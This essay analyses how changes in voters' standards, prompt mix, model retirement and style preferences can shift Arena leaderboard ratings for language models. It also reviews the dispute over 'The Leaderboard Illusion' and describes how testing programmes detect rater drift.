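If a site published the share of each model's answers that voters accept, voters' rising standards would make an unchanged model seem to get worse every month. In a ranking based on wins, the effect depends on how the analyst counts rejections.

One common method treats a rejection as a tie and gives each model half a win. *CoArena* (2026), a platform for comparing AI agents, records "both unacceptable" as a separate label because it is a judgement of quality, but counts it as a tie in the ratings because it expresses no preference between the two agents. But half-wins for rejections pull the two scores together, just as they do for ordinary ties.

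The Arena figures for 2024 show how large this effect could be. Suppose 63.5% of votes on a pair are decisive, the 2024 average for frozen pairs, and the stronger model wins 66.5% of them. The other 36.5% are ties and rejections, which count as half-wins. The stronger model's score is then

0.635 × 0.665 + 0.365 × 0.5 = 0.605

or 60.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 74 rating points. If rejections rise by 14 percentage points, only 49.5% of votes are decisive. The stronger model still wins 66.5% of those, but its score falls to 58.2% and its lead to 57 points.

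| Decisive share of all votes | Stronger model's score | Lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.5% | 119 |
| 63.5% | 60.5% | 74 |
| 49.5% | 58.2% | 57 |

The lead shrinks by 17 points even though no voter has changed their mind about which answer is better. This is an illustration rather than a reconstruction of any real pair, because it starts from an average for all of 2024.

Like a fall in discrimination, this shrinkage can give identical models different scores if they faced voters at different times. With the figures above, two identical models that met the same weaker opponent before and after the change would end up 17 points apart if nothing else connected them. But across the whole site, the monthly share of rejections varied between 13.8% and 20.6% and ended near where it began, as better models kept arriving. The shrinkage would therefore have grown mainly for older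 models that remained on the site.

The half-win method can distort ratings even when standards don't change. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, points out that draws in chess are more common between strong players, so a rating system that ignores this may estimate their strength unreliably. Rejections on Arena followed the opposite pattern, with voters rejecting both answers in 20.4% of comparisons among the weakest third of frozen pairs and 14.5% among the strongest third. If the decisive votes were equally lopsided in both groups, and ties equally common, the half-win method would shrink the gaps between weak models more than those between strong models.

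Chen and colleagues' ratings count ties and rejections as half-wins. When they recalculated the ratings from decisive votes alone, the two sets had a correlation of 0.999, so the choice of method made little difference to the broad order of the models. But correlation doesn't depend on a scale's unit, so it would be just as high if one method halved every gap between models. Because the 129 models differ so much in quality, the correlation could also stay this high even if the top models' ratings shifted by several points.

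### How Arena counts rejections

Arena seems to have used the half-win method early on. In *Human level representation?*, an online discussion opened by a user called ehalit, a participant quoted leaderboard code that scored both ties and "both are bad" votes as 0.5. Another idea in the discussion was to count a rejection as a win for human intelligence against both models. The voters' standard would then be a competitor with its own score, which would rise as voters became stricter.

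How LMArena currently handles ties and rejections is less clear. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announced the public release of the code behind all its leaderboards. Its short example fits a ranking to the 140,000 conversations released in 2025 without first removing ties or rejections. The code must therefore either convert these votes into numbers or drop them, but neither *Arena-Rank* nor Arena's *FAQ* specifies which.

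Since July 2025, Arena has promised to record every change of method in its changelog. As of 26 October 2026, the changelog listed no change in how ties or rejections count. If Arena still used half-wins in July 2025, it probably still does, and the illustration above applies to ordinary battles. If it had already begun to drop rejections by then, strictness would no longer shrink the leads in this way, but it could still change the ranking by removing more votes on some kinds of prompt than on others.

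A recent change at Arena would work in the opposite direction. Arena now turns some ordinary chats into blind battles and discards the battle if the user skips the vote, so all the votes it collects this way are decisive. Suppose these made up a quarter of the votes on the pair in the illustration, and the stronger model won 66.5% of them too. The decisive share would rise from 49.5% to about 62%, and the lead under the half-win method would grow from 57 to 72 points. Almost all the apparent decline would disappear, even though the voters would be as strict as before.

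## When the questions and the voting page change

A model's score depends on what people ask as well as on who votes. Models have different strengths, and a single score averages over kinds of question, weighted by how often people ask each kind. If model A wins 60% of votes against model B on coding prompts and 45% on all others, A wins a majority overall only when more than a third of the votes are on coding prompts.

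| Coding prompts as a share of all prompts | A's share of wins | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 47% | −19 |
| 30% | 49.5% | −3 |
| 40% | 51% | 7 |

Model A overtakes model B as coding prompts become more common, although neither model has changed and every voter judges as before. The arithmetic is the same as for a changing mix of voters, but Arena keeps the text of the prompts, so analysts can measure the mix of prompts and partly correct for it.

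### How much rankings differ between topics

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the 135,634 votes in Arena's 2025 release by topic. An AI model described each prompt in a few words, software grouped the descriptions into 400 clusters, and the researchers arranged these into 53 broader categories with another AI model's help. Programming and software made up about 30% of the prompts.

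They then ranked the models by win rate in each category. For home maintenance, the order was almost the same as the overall order, with a correlation above 0.93. The correlation was 0.70 for the visible parts of websites and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the release was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 rose from 19th overall to first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30.

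Chance may partly explain the lowest correlations, because they are the extremes of 53 categories and smaller categories give noisier rankings. Win rates also don't account for the strength of a model's opponents. Still, MiniMax-M1's win rate in mathematics was more than eight standard errors from its win rate elsewhere. A gap that large would be very unlikely to occur by chance even once among the roughly 2,800 combinations of model and category.

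Moondra and colleagues found that rankings based on Arena's own task labels predicted votes little better than the overall ranking did. But several of those labels, such as "specificity" and "real world", are so broad that they can apply to prompts on any subject.

Models from the same company also tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Bakshi and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and checked where each model did better or worse than its score predicted. Versions of the same model tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same topics, and a company's different models showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. A shift in topics would therefore tend to raise or lower a company's models together.

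The kind of question also affects how informative a vote is. More than 1,000 prompts in the 2025 release were simple greetings, such as "hi there". The answers often barely differed, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time. Jung and colleagues also examined 2,143 mathematics questions for which two AI judges agreed on the correct answers. Voters chose the correct answer 74% of the time when only one was correct, but still picked a winner 56% of the time when both were. A change in the prompt mix can therefore alter how well voters, on average, distinguish better answers from worse ones, as well as the balance between models.

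### What people asked

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The share in Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. The share in Chinese rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, then fell to 6.2% by January 2025. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the site's own decisions can influence what people ask.

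Some questions recur from month to month. In a sample of prompts that Arena sent to the AI company Cohere, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

LMArena analysed votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025. Prompts on the redesigned site came in more than 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English. LMArena labelled 37% of prompts as hard, 26% as coding, 21% as instruction following, 12% as creative writing and 7% as mathematics, and a prompt could have several labels. Hard prompts and coding were substantially more common than in earlier data, while instruction following, mathematics and creative writing were less common.

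### When the labels change instead of the questions

The fall in instruction-following prompts was largely an artefact of LMArena's switch to a different AI model for labelling prompts. It had replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek V3, which applies the instruction-following label less often.

LMArena had tested both labellers on a small set of prompts. Four larger models provided the reference labels, and a label counted as correct if at least two of them gave it. Precision is the share of labelled prompts that deserve the label, and recall is the share of deserving prompts that receive it. For instruction following, Llama had a precision of 57% and a recall of 89%, while DeepSeek had a precision of 89% and a recall of 70%. The share of prompts that a labeller marks is

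labelled share = true share × recall / precision

The true share, meaning the share according to the reference labels, can also be calculated from the published accuracy figures. The approximate results for the test set are below.

| Category | True share | Marked by the old labeller | Marked by the new labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 18% | 28% | 14% |
| Hard prompts | 41% | 26% | 31% |
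| Mathematics | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| Creative writing | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Changing the labeller alone halves the share of prompts marked as instruction following. It also raises the share marked as hard by about a fifth, so part of the reported rise in hard prompts may be an artefact too, although LMArena offered this explanation only for instruction following. The change of labeller can't explain the fall in creative writing, because both labellers marked the same share of prompts as creative writing.

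Relabelling all the prompts with the new model would prevent such false trends. Arena did something similar in October 2025, when it narrowed its coding category. The old rule had included text that only resembled code, such as text with formatting symbols. Arena applied the new rule to old votes as well, so the category shrank for every period instead of dropping suddenly in October.

### Newer changes in the prompt mix

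In August 2025, a popular new image model from Google, nicknamed nano-banana, drew many people to Arena to generate images. Some asked for them in parts of the site that could not produce images. Arena removed these requests from the ranking for questions about images and then from the text ranking.

A larger change came in 2026, when Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into blind battles. The new votes shifted the mix of prompts towards long prompts, hard prompts, coding and instruction following. Arena also added such votes from the previous two months and warned that the scores of models active in that period might shift slightly. Arena adjusts for bias in these votes, but the adjustments do not restore the earlier mix. The changelog gives no percentages, so outsiders can't calculate how far the mix has moved.

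New features on the site may also change what people ask in text battles. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the site added a mode for AI agents in June and let users connect it to their code repositories in August. If programmers now take large tasks to that mode, the text leaderboard may receive fewer of them.

Chen and colleagues measured a rise in rejections that neither recorded prompt features nor updates to the voting page explained. But their data ended in August 2024, before any of these changes.

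### Scores with one old model held fixed

LMArena tracked how scores had moved by estimating them for different dates while keeping Mixtral at 1,114 points. It did this for all prompts together and separately for categories such as coding, creative writing and hard prompts. The separate estimates help identify why a score changed. If a model's overall score falls while its score in every category stays level, the mix of prompts has probably changed. A fall in every category probably involves something other than the mix, although questions can also become harder within a category.

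The prompt mix affects other models' scores even when Mixtral's score is held fixed. If Mixtral does worse against those models on coding than on other tasks, a larger share of coding prompts will tend to raise their scores.

Arena has since released the history of its published leaderboards, including scores by category. The average score of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. The history shows when a model's score moved and in which categories, but outsiders would need the votes and prompts to find out why.

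LMArena attributed the score changes in its 2025 analysis partly to shifting preferences. It also identified a new feature of the voting page as a main contributor.

### Voting again in the same conversation

The new feature let people keep voting in the same conversation, with two new models each time. LMArena compared scores based only on first votes with scores based on all votes. Adding the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and a large Qwen3 model, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

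One possible reason is that some models are better than others at continuing a conversation that another model has partly written. To test this, LMArena looked only at battles in which the last winning answer came from a Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results then fell much less between the first and second votes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell even less. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also did worse in later votes, while ChatGPT-4o barely changed. Limiting the earlier answers to OpenAI models gave mixed results.

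The Gemini result could also come from differences in the questions people ask. A conversation in which a Gemini model has just won may be about something Gemini models do well. Later votes also come only from people who chose to continue, and their questions may differ from those of people who stop after one vote. A cleaner test would give the same two models the same follow-up question and vary whether a Gemini model or another model wrote the earlier answer.

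The Gemini result resembles the bias towards models from the same company that Arena later found in battles made from ordinary chats. Arena adjusts for that bias, but it is unclear from the changelog whether the adjustment also covers follow-up votes on the main voting page.

Follow-up votes also give someone who votes dozens of times in one conversation far more influence than someone who votes once, because LMArena's ranking counts every vote. In its statistics on prompts, LMArena counted each continuous conversation only once, so that long ones would not dominate.

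This change to the page could also affect comparisons between models from different periods. A model that left Arena before the redesign has no votes of the new kind. If follow-up votes lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, they lower it relative to retired models that never had to continue a rival's conversation. This is the timing problem from the discussion of pairwise votes, because the change affects only some of the models.

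### The argument about retired models

Singh and colleagues argue that this problem affects much of the leaderboard. Their team came from Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and from several universities and research institutes. They studied 243 public models between January 2024 and April 2025. Their argument has four premises:

1. Which of two models is better depends on the task.
2. The mix of tasks on Arena changes over time.
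3. Arena stops showing many models, so these receive no votes on the newer tasks.
4. The Bradley–Terry model compares old and new models through shared opponents, which works only if the conditions of comparison stay the same.

If all four premises are true, the scores of retired and current models come from different questions, and comparisons between them can be wrong. Singh and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with chess and tennis. If Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis, Tom is probably better than Ronald at chess, but the results don't show which of them is better at tennis.

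The evidence for the first two premises is good. Jung and colleagues found that models' ranks vary by topic, and the language shares show that the prompts have changed.

For the third premise, Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as "silently deprecated", meaning that Arena had cut their share of battles to almost zero without notice. Arena's public code listed only 47 models as retired. The two counts add up to 252, so at least nine models were in both, and between 158 and 196 of the silent retirements were missing from the list, which is most of the 243 models. The retirement rate differed modestly between groups: 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for models with public weights but restricted licences or undisclosed training details, and 89% for fully open-source models.

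### A simulation with one model removed

To show how the premises work together, Singh and colleagues simulated votes on four models, A to D, and two tasks. They set the chance of each result in advance. For example, B had a 90% chance of beating D on the first task but only a 20% chance on the second. The simulation had two phases of 1,000 battles each. Most battles in the first phase used the first task, and the second phase used more of the second task.

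One version kept all four models throughout, while the other removed D after the first phase. With D removed, A and D ranked lower than in the full version, and B and C ranked higher. D was not compared on the task that suited it better. Its early results still affected the scores of the remaining models, because the statistical model was fitted to all the votes together.

The simulation shows that retiring models can reorder even the models that stay, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens on Arena. B's win rate against D falls from 90% to 20% between tasks, a swing of more than 600 rating points. That is a much larger reversal than one would expect between most kinds of prompt.

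In a milder hypothetical case, model D equals model C except on coding, where it leads by 60 points. D then leads by 12 points overall when coding makes up 20% of prompts, and by 24 when it makes up 40%. If Arena retires D before coding's share rises from 20% to 40%, D's score misses the 12 points it would have gained against C. That is enough to matter between neighbours on the leaderboard, but it would not turn a weak model into a leading one.

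Arena's weighting of votes does not solve this problem and may make it worse. In July 2025, Arena revised its method of giving more weight to votes on pairs of models that appear less often, partly because retired models cannot collect new votes. If a pair that includes a retired model has 200 votes and a current pair has 2,000, each vote on the first pair counts ten times as much. This balances the pairs but gives more influence to votes on older questions. Arena has also confirmed that battles with models no longer on the leaderboard still affect the other models' scores.

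### The risk of a broken chain of comparisons

Singh and colleagues also warn that if Arena retired so many models that no chain of battles connected two groups, the Bradley–Terry model could not put both groups on one scale. A shared scale also requires each group to win at least one battle against the other. If one group won every battle between them, the best-fitting gap between the groups would be infinite.

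One simulation used seven models with known strengths. With 2,000 battles spread across many pairs, the ranking method recovered the correct order. When only some pairs could meet, it put four of the models in the wrong order.

They did not show that Arena's real network of battles had split into disconnected groups, and evidence from a large part of the period makes this unlikely. In the votes that Bakshi and colleagues studied, which ran to August 2024, 2,650 pairs of models had at least 50 decisive votes each. With 129 models in the data, each model had an average of about 41 opponents with that many votes. But old and new votes in a well-connected network may still concern different questions, so the argument about shifting prompts still holds.

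### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promised to explain more clearly how LMArena retires models and to mark the retired ones. By April 2026, Arena was keeping a public list of all models retired from battles. Its policy allows it to retire a model that is no longer publicly accessible, that has a newer version, or that models from several companies beat on both price and score.

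The reply did not address the argument that old and new scores are hard to compare because the prompts change. Arena later implicitly accepted part of this argument by introducing a "preliminary" label, but the label applies to models tested before their release, not to models that have stopped receiving votes.

Most of the reply concerned other claims. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models on the leaderboard and put the share at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides counted different things. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and other models with public weights received 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

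The two sides also disagreed about private testing. Singh and colleagues found that companies could test several unreleased versions and publish only the best score, and they identified 27 private versions from Meta in early 2025. This can inflate a score through luck, even if voters and prompts stay the same. One passage of *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten versions, and another puts it at about 50 points for twenty. LMArena replied that the gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

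Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, entering two identical copies of a Cohere model that works with images. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores did not show a real difference. But a company that can choose the higher of two scores benefits from chance even when its models are identical. New votes after the release would gradually remove this advantage.

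Neither side measured how much model retirement and changing prompts had together moved scores on the real leaderboard. Arena could test this using models with public weights, because it could run the same versions again. It could return several of them to battles for a few thousand votes and compare their new scores with their old ones. Reweighting the new votes to give each topic and language its old share would then show how much of any change came from a shift in the mix of topics and languages.

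## When the style that voters favour changes

Voters respond to an answer's presentation as well as its content. A taste for long answers or bullet points raises the scores of models that write that way because, unlike a voter's severity, it does not cancel out when two answers are compared. Arena adjusts its scores for style by estimating how much each style feature influences votes. If that influence changes over the years, a single estimate will be wrong for some of the votes.

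### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the adjustment, which Arena calls style control. For length alone, the formula is

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

As before, a and b are the models' strengths. The style coefficient γ is the advantage associated with extra length. LMSYS measured length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their total so that only relative differences matter. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The full version has similar terms for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

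The calculation can separate length from strength because the relative length of two models' answers varies from one vote to the next. Suppose A and B each win half the votes when their answers are equally long, but A wins 57% when its answer is twice as long. Doubling the length then goes with a gain of about 50 rating points. If A's answers are usually twice as long, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model rates A nearly 50 points higher than B, while the adjusted model rates them equally. *RSI Arena* (2026) explains that adjusted scores predict how often each model would win if the two answers had the same style.

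In the first adjusted ranking, GPT-4o mini dropped from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. *RSI Arena* reports that the adjusted ranking was optional until it became the leaderboard's default view in May 2025.

LMSYS normalised each style difference to make the coefficients comparable. If this means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, the 2024 length coefficient of 0.249 corresponds to an advantage of 43 rating points for an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text correspond to only 3 to 5 points each.

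Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, reached a similar figure for length with a different set of features. They analysed a public subset of Arena votes and multiplied each feature's coefficient by the average difference in that feature between the two answers. Greater length added 41 points, when 50 points separated the first model from the tenth. Easier reading added 11 points and a more positive tone 8, while greater formality subtracted 15. With AI judges, greater length added 48 points, but they slightly preferred text that was harder to read.

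The 41 points measure the longer answer's advantage in an average battle, not how much length inflates any model's score. A model whose answers are longer than its rival's in half its battles, and shorter by similar amounts in the other half, gains almost nothing from length.

### Longer answers may also be better

A style coefficient measures an association, so it can show that longer answers win more often, but not that voters like length for its own sake. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps may be both longer and better.

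Suppose an answer twice as long gains 50 points, 30 because the extra content is useful and 20 because voters like long answers. The adjustment removes all 50, so a thorough model also loses the 30 points it earned for useful content.

The size of a coefficient also depends on which other features are in the formula, as Arena's published estimates show.

| Feature | August 2024 | August 2024, without length | April 2025, with tone and emoji added |
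|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

Without length in the formula, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found similar overlaps in about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed arena. In those votes, bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable associations with winning.

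Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, checked how much length matters when accuracy is equal. They used 128,317 English-language battles from two public Arena releases, one covering June to August 2024 and the other April to July 2025. An AI judge scored every answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy. They then estimated the value of accuracy and thirteen style features together, using a statistical model with a separate term for each AI model.

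When two answers were judged equally accurate but one was a standard deviation longer, a voter of average taste preferred the longer one 60% of the time. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, the longer answer would be about three times as long. The same voter preferred a perfectly accurate answer to one scoring 7 for accuracy only 57% of the time, so the extra length influenced the vote more than the last three points of accuracy. Serious errors mattered much more, since an answer scoring 7 beat one scoring 3 in 73% of cases.

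Accuracy therefore probably doesn't explain the whole preference for length. But the researchers told the judge to ignore helpfulness, so a longer answer could still win because it covered more of the question. The accuracy scores were also imprecise. When a second AI judge rescored a sample, it put only 46% of the first judge's middle-range answers in that range.

### A model tuned to voters' taste

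In April 2025, Arena listed a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one Meta released to the public. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the customized model's battles and added the public version to the site.

The same month, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended Arena's adjustment to cover emoji and tone. An AI model classified the tone of each answer, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for style, tone and emoji together lowered the rank of the experimental Maverick and raised that of Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral style.

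Voters continued to like the experimental version. In LMArena's example ranking, which used votes from mid-April to late July 2025 and did not adjust for style, it was still in the top ten, 6 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since voters did not see the models' names, the controversy could hardly have affected their choices.

As of April 2026, Arena requires a company that offers a model on the site before its release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released version differs, the model comes off the leaderboard until Arena can test it again. A company may still tune a model to voters' taste if it releases that same model.

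A developer may not even have to retrain its model to suit a change in taste. Fradkin and colleagues simulated users with different tastes and turned each user's strongest preferences into at most four instructions, such as a request for tables or concise answers. They then gave these instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their statistical model predicted that the intended user would prefer the tailored answer to an ordinary one 68% of the time, but that a user of average taste would do so only 49% of the time. Links accounted for 42% of the gain, although the statistical model counts a link in an answer's favour whether or not the link works.

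A model tuned to the average voter could gain points in the same way, and lose them if the average taste changed.

### If taste changes but the coefficient does not

Using a single coefficient for all dates is right only if voters' taste stays constant. Suppose models A and B are identical and write longer answers than their rivals. Voters value this extra length at 50 points in 2025 and 20 points in 2026. A gets all its votes in 2025 and B gets all its votes in 2026, against the same rivals, whose style does not change. With similar numbers of votes from each year, the single coefficient would be about 35 points for the extra length.

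| | A, judged in 2025 | B, judged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage from length | 50 | 20 |
| Amount the adjustment removes | 35 | 35 |
| Error left in the score | +15 | −15 |

A ends up 30 points above B, the same gap as without the adjustment, because subtracting 35 points from both models does not change the difference between them. The adjustment makes both models' scores more comparable with those of models that write shorter answers, but it does not correct for the change in voters' taste.

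The remaining error equals the style's true value at the time minus its estimated value. It is zero for a model that writes like its rivals, and it has the opposite sign for a model that writes less than they do.

The effect on Arena would probably be smaller than in this example. Suppose the value of length fell by a fifth from the 2024 estimate of 43 points per standard deviation. Identical models judged before and after the fall would be about 9 points apart if their answers averaged one standard deviation longer than their rivals', and about 4 points apart if the average difference in length were half as large. Few models are likely to reach 9 points, because the standard deviation is measured across single battles, and models' averages vary less than that. But a gap of a few points can still matter near the top of the leaderboard.

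### Has taste in style changed?

In July 2025, LMArena reported that its style coefficients had been "fairly stable". It included a chart but gave no numbers or margins of error in the text. The statement makes a large change unlikely, but a shift of a tenth might still count as fairly stable.

The two sets of published coefficients agree in direction. Between August 2024 and April 2025, the length coefficient fell from 0.249 to 0.238, a drop of about 2 rating points per standard deviation. The later formula also included tone and emoji, which could explain a difference this small. Neither announcement gave the dates of its votes, so the two estimates may also be based on many of the same votes.

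Chen and colleagues' study of rejections offers some indirect evidence about voters' taste in style in 2024. The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat that year. The study's ratings did not adjust for style, so a model could count as stronger partly because of its style. If voters had lost much of their taste for that style, the stronger models should have won less often. However, the vote share would not reveal a change in taste for features that were equally common in strong and weak models.

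Searches found no published estimate that extends Arena's series beyond July 2025. *RSI Arena*, published in October 2026, compared its coefficients with those Arena published in 2024. But it used fewer than 2,000 votes from a different site, so a difference between the two sets could reflect its voters, models or questions.

The study by Fradkin and colleagues came out after LMArena's analysis but uses votes that are no more recent. It pooled the 2024 and 2025 releases, so its main estimates average voters' taste over both periods. The difference between its length coefficient of 0.39 and LMArena's 0.249 is not evidence of a growing taste for length, because the two studies measured length in different units and adjusted for different features.

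Researchers could compare the two releases directly, because both are public and LMArena's public ranking code includes the method behind style control. In the English-language sample that Fradkin and colleagues used, 45% of the battles came from 2024 and 55% from 2025. By a rough calculation, that would be enough to detect a change of about 5 rating points per standard deviation of length. Searches found no published comparison. Even if researchers found a change, its cause would still be uncertain.

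### Why a style coefficient can change

The most obvious cause is that the same voters' tastes change. For example, people who once liked detailed answers might grow tired of reading them. To isolate this cause, researchers would need to follow the same people as they judged similar questions over time.

Arena's public releases do not allow this, because they rarely link one person's votes across sessions. Fradkin and colleagues treated every battle as independent, so they could not separate lasting differences between voters from changes in one person's taste between battles. Estimating an individual's taste also takes many votes. In their simulations, 40 comparisons per user captured only 58% of the possible benefit of knowing that user's taste.

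An experiment could avoid some of these problems. In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Showing the same people long and short versions of the same saved answers, and repeating the test a year later, would keep the voters, questions and content constant.

A coefficient can also change because different people are voting. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that the average voter prefers longer answers, but that 9% prefer shorter ones. Voters were more divided on tables and emoji. A voter of average taste would choose an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, but 42% of voters would prefer the answer without the table, and 46% would prefer an answer without emoji.

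These differences are large enough for a new mix of voters to look like a change in taste. The researchers estimate that an answer one standard deviation longer gains an average of 68 rating points. If the half of voters who care least about length went from casting half the votes to casting three quarters, the average gain would fall to about 47 points, although nobody's taste had changed. A change in voters' ages could cause such a shift if the age differences in the HUMAINE study reflect taste in style.

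Which model is best also depends on the user's taste. Fradkin and colleagues compared ten models using simulated users and real prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the average user, but another model was best for 53% of users. Differences in taste for style alone changed the best model for 27% of users. A system that used only the prompt to choose among the ten models' answers would beat Gemini's answer 54% of the time, and one that also used the user's taste would beat it 65% of the time. The researchers predicted these results from past votes and did not collect new votes to check them.

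The effect of style also depends on the kind of question. Caoui found that bold text, tables and lists helped most in requests for information or practical guidance. Complex language helped in mathematics and coding but usually hurt in practical guidance. If coding prompts became more common, the coefficient for readability could fall even if voters' tastes stayed the same. In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style by default because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Estimating coefficients separately for each kind of question would show whether a change in the overall coefficient came from a shift in the mix of questions.

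Finally, a coefficient can change because models have become more alike in style. If all models wrote answers of the same length, the votes could not be used to estimate how length affects voters' choices. Smaller differences in length make the estimate less certain. Halving the spread of these differences roughly doubles the margin of error, so it takes about four times as many votes to restore the precision.

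Normalisation can also make voters' taste appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose voters give 100 points for each unit of relative difference in length, and the standard deviation of that difference is 0.4. The normalised coefficient is their product, 40 points. If models' answers become more similar in length and the standard deviation falls to 0.2, the coefficient falls to 20 points, although voters still give 100 points per unit. To detect a real change in taste, analysts would have to compare how many points voters give at different times for a fixed difference, such as one answer being twice as long as the other.

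Models' writing styles changed in different ways between 2024 and 2025. Caoui found that answers from OpenAI's models became easier to read, while those from Anthropic's became more complex. Answers from OpenAI and Google models also became more assertive, while Anthropic's changed little in this respect. Answers may still have become more similar in length and formatting. If they did, a change in voters' taste would distort comparisons among current models less, but it could still distort comparisons with older models that wrote in a different style.

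## How testing programmes detect raters whose standards move

Arena's voters almost never judge an answer that someone else judged a year earlier, so it is hard to tell a change in the voters from a change in the models or prompts. Testing programmes face a similar problem when they reuse an examination question. Different raters may mark it each year, and average marks can rise either because students write better answers or because raters have become more lenient. To help tell which, the programmes have raters re-mark some of the answers from an earlier year.

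### Checks built into the marking

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren. A second rater marks a random 5% of the answers in assessments with large samples and 25% in those with smaller ones, according to NCES's *Mathematics Interrater Agreement*. Supervisors also review marked answers to check that each rater is applying the marking guide correctly. NCES's *Backreading* sets a target of reviewing at least 5% of all raters' work each day.

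Double marking compares raters with colleagues working at the same time. It can expose one rater who has become stricter than the rest, but if the whole panel becomes stricter together, its members will agree with each other as much as before. To detect that, a programme needs a standard from outside the panel.

Testing programmes can use pre-scored answers to detect changes in a rater's standards. Experts agree on marks for a set of answers that covers the usual range of quality, and the programme mixes these answers into the raters' ordinary queue. A rater whose marks fall further and further below the experts' marks is becoming more severe. The check depends on keeping the same answers and expert marks, because experts who choose a new set each year may have changed their own standards.

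In trend scoring, current raters mark answers from an earlier examination, and analysts compare the new marks with the old ones. In 2020, for example, NAEP's raters rescored answers that nine-year-olds had written for a 2012 reading test, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. The answers are identical, so a consistent difference in marks must come from the marking.

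| Check | One rater becomes stricter | All raters become stricter together |
|---|---|---|
| Second mark in the same year | Visible | Hidden |
| Review by a supervisor | Visible | Visible only if the supervisor's standards stay the same |
| Pre-scored answers | Visible | Visible |
| Trend scoring | Visible with enough rescored answers per rater | Visible |

Hidden repeats, unlike these checks, require a rater to mark the same answer twice, which tests whether the rater's own verdicts have changed. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, used them to check two annotators who labelled examples, some of them as "annoying". One annotator gave the same label to 61 of 80 repeated examples, and the other to 67. The second annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none from it. The same annotator had called 5.6% of the examples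 from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. A real shift of that size would change only three or four labels in 80, so there were too few repeats to confirm it or rule it out.

### False drift in trend scoring

Trend scoring can produce false alarms if analysts choose which old answers to rescore by their original marks. Suppose raters accept or reject each answer and decide correctly nine times out of ten. Of 1,000 answers, 900 should be accepted. The raters accept 820 and reject 180, and half of those rejections are mistakes.

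A year later, the programme rescores 100 of the accepted answers and 100 of the rejected ones. Raters with exactly the same standards accept about 89 of the first hundred and 50 of the second. Acceptances rise from 100 to about 139 because the programme picked an unusually large number of answers that had been rejected by chance the first time, but the increase makes the raters seem much more lenient.

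Selecting answers by mark is useful because a random sample may contain too few answers with a rare mark to show whether raters are using that mark correctly. NAEP selects some answers in proportion to how common each mark was and the rest in equal numbers from each mark.

The remedy is to compare the later marks with second marks from the original year. In the example, a second rater in the first year would also have accepted about half of the answers that the first rater rejected. The later raters did the same, so the standard has not changed. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) presents tests that make this comparison separately for each group of answers that received the same first mark, then combine the results.

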